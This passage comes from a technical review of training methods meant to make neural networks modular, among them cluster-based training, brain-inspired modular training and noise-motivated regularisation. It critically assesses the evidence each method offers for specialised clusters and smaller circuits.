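| 4 | 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 0.61 |

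The last column converts $C$ into an inside share of absolute weight, with the formula

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{(k-1)(1-C)/C}}.$$

This assumes equal clusters and weights that follow the same kind of distribution inside and between clusters, differing only in typical size. With eight clusters, a $C$ of 0.946 could leave almost 40 per cent of the absolute weight between clusters. The loss term acts on those weights much like L2 regularisation, which shrinks large weights quickly but has little effect on small ones. If a few large weights make up most of the weight between clusters, $f$ would be higher than in the table. Setting the weights between clusters to zero and measuring the model's loss would show whether they still matter.

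Even with two clusters, the estimated inside share is slightly below 0.9, the level at which Béna and Goodman's blocks were still only weakly specialised.

### What changed between versions

The third version, renamed *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, withdraws the claim in that early version's title. The early version concluded that the clusters specialise, but the third reports that clustered models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones and show no more task specialisation.

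| Experiment | Early version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clusters switched on or off | Clusters specialise in certain classes; no ordinary network for comparison | The ordinary network's clusters specialise too |
| GPT-2 small | Most samples need only one or two clusters | Single clusters fail on 80 per cent of samples |
| Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry | Not included | Hardly any specialisation |
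| Modular addition | Same algorithm as in ordinary networks | Same |
| Size of CIFAR-10 circuits | 61 per cent larger without clustering | Same |

The CIFAR-10 result shows most clearly why the conclusion changed. In the clustered network, some clusters, such as one for trucks and another for deer, could identify nearly all the images of a class by themselves, and removing them made the network fail on that class. But arbitrary blocks of neurons in an ordinary network behave in a similar way, so the result is not strong evidence that clustering made these groups specialize.

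A bias towards certain classes could explain this. If a network with only one active cluster labels every image "truck", its accuracy on trucks is 100 per cent, even though it can't distinguish trucks from anything else. Any 16 of a layer's 64 neurons are likely to raise the scores of some classes more than others, and removing neurons that raise the score for "deer" will make the network misclassify deer. A fairer measure would also count how often the network labels other images "truck".

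The early GPT-2 experiment included an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same text. Golechha and colleagues kept one of four clusters of MLP neurons active at a time and tested only samples that the intact model had predicted correctly. About 30 per cent of samples depended on all four clusters in the ordinary model, compared with about 1 per cent in the clustered model. In the main text, they interpret this to mean that most samples need only one or two clusters.

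An appendix defines the counts differently, so that a count of one means that one cluster fails on its own while each of the other three succeeds. A high share of such samples would show that the clusters are largely interchangeable rather than specialised. It could also mean that the MLP neurons matter little for those predictions, since the attention layers stay active throughout.

The attention layers are also a problem for the method. In GPT-2, the researchers clustered only the matrices that carry the residual stream into the MLP neurons. Between MLP layers, attention can still move information from any block of the stream to any other. Twelve well-separated matrices, one per layer, therefore don't amount to four separate paths through the model.

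For modular addition, the researchers compared the strength of each frequency in the number embeddings and found a pattern like the one in ordinary networks, so clustering hadn't changed the algorithm. They didn't establish whether each cluster handled its own frequencies, which is what one would hope for.

### The case for smaller circuits

Specialisation may not be the only benefit that matters. To find the circuit for one class, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to recognising it. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25 per cent more weights than the clustered network's, so clustering made them 38 per cent smaller. They report similar results on MNIST. Someone who wants to know how the clustered network recognises ships therefore has fewer connections to trace, even if no cluster specialises in ships.

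This benefit is probably real and not just the result of leaving the deleted weights out of the count. The clustered layer connects 64 neurons to 64 others, and with four clusters, 3,072 of its 4,096 weights run between clusters. Those are only about 1 per cent of the network's roughly 267,000 weights. Deleting them can't explain the whole difference unless the circuits have fewer than about 5,000 weights.

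A likelier reason is the preceding layer, whose 64 neurons each have 4,096 incoming weights. In the clustered network, each neuron in the next layer depends on only 16 of those 64, so a circuit that doesn't need some of the later neurons can often drop earlier ones too, along with their incoming weights. The circuit would then be smaller because there are fewer connections per neuron, which doesn't require the clusters to have different functions.

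Smaller circuits may not even require clusters. A good control would be a network with the same number of weights missing from that layer, but at random positions. If its circuits were just as small, the benefit would come from sparsity. Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers suggests this is possible, since training for sparsity alone produced much smaller circuits.

Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that dividing a layer into blocks would make its features easier to find. A layer with $n$ neurons can hold a number of nearly independent directions that grows exponentially with $n$. Dividing it into $k$ blocks reduces this number to the sum for $k$ much smaller layers, which leaves fewer possible features to search for. But the argument only limits how many features the layer could represent, which may be more than it does represent, and they acknowledge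 that the simpler layer is less expressive.

Smaller circuits are therefore a reason to use this kind of training, but they give only weak support for trusting the score. The original hope was that an analyst could study one cluster and ignore the others, and a 38 per cent reduction in connections falls far short of that.

### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a method that uses neither clusters nor a modularity score. They call it brain-inspired modular training, because long connections in a brain cost energy and space. Each neuron has a position in a plane, with every layer at its own height, and the training loss includes the penalty

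$$\lambda \sum d\,|w|, \qquad d = A\,|x - x'| + h,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the horizontal positions of the two neurons and $h$ is the distance between layers. With $A = 0$ this is ordinary L1 regularisation. With a larger $A$, a connection costs more the further sideways it runs, so neurons that work together do better close to each other.

Gradient descent can get stuck with two useful neurons on the wrong sides of a layer. So every 200 steps, the method takes the neurons with the most total weight and, for each one, makes the swap within its layer that shortens the wiring most. The neurons keep their connections when they move, so the network's outputs stay the same.

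On a task with two unrelated formulas, one using inputs 2 and 4 and the other using inputs 1 and 3, the network split into two separate parts. L1 regularisation alone didn't produce this split. Training for modularity lowered MNIST accuracy only slightly, from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, but it raised the loss on one formula about elevenfold, from a very low level.

Liu and colleagues judged the modules mainly by looking at drawings of the networks, in which thicker lines stand for larger weights. They drew every weight, but note that the eye can't see very thin lines. Anyone judging by eye therefore ignores weights below some threshold, whose exact value is unknown.

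A clean drawing of a network can be misleading. One network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel branches, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare the branches to majority voting, but if each branch could find the answer alone, the other two would still outvote any error when one was removed.

More likely, each branch only narrows down the answer. Two of the branches arrange the 59 numbers in a circle. There, the correct answer might score 1 while its neighbour scores $\cos(2\pi/59)$, or 0.994. Adding the scores from several circles with different orderings widens that gap. Although the three branches are separate in the weights, they are parts of one calculation, so an analyst who studied only one would misunderstand how the network adds.

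Soligo and colleagues adapted the method to agents that move around a grid. They replaced the absolute weight in the penalty with a logarithm, which favours one strong connection over two weaker ones with the same total. After training, they pruned the smallest weights and trained further without the penalty. The networks developed separate parts for movement along each axis. The researchers checked what these parts did by editing weights before running the agent, which gives better evidence than a score.

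Some of the separation may have made the networks worse at the task, however. In the environments with moving obstacles, the parts became fully independent under the strongest penalties, the networks relied increasingly on the goal's position rather than the obstacles', and the success rate fell moderately. That makes sense, because an agent needs both coordinates of an obstacle to know whether it blocks the next square, and parts that each use one axis can't combine them. In another task, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. Both parts kept using the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty, because the task is impossible without it.

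They also used modularity scores as a target when detecting the parts. Their version of Louvain merges clusters to maximise the sum of isolation and agreement with activation clusters. This raised average isolation by 16.8 per cent and agreement by 33.7 per cent compared with standard Louvain. The procedure maximises these two quantities, so the gains are expected and are little evidence that the clusters are better.

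In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), a modularity score rose steadily with regularisation strength in networks whose penalty depended on distance, but peaked at a weaker strength in the other networks. The score of a network trained this way therefore partly reflects the regularisation strength that the researchers chose.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* argues that standard training tends to miss modular solutions even when the task is modular. Poisson noise grows with a neuron's activity, so every unnecessary connection from an active neuron adds noise to the next layer. The paper derives a penalty on weights and activations that imitates this effect, and finds that it makes neurons more selective and networks more modular. It also reports greater robustness and better generalisation to new combinations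 of familiar parts. Rescaling neurons could not produce these gains, because they are changes in what the network can do.
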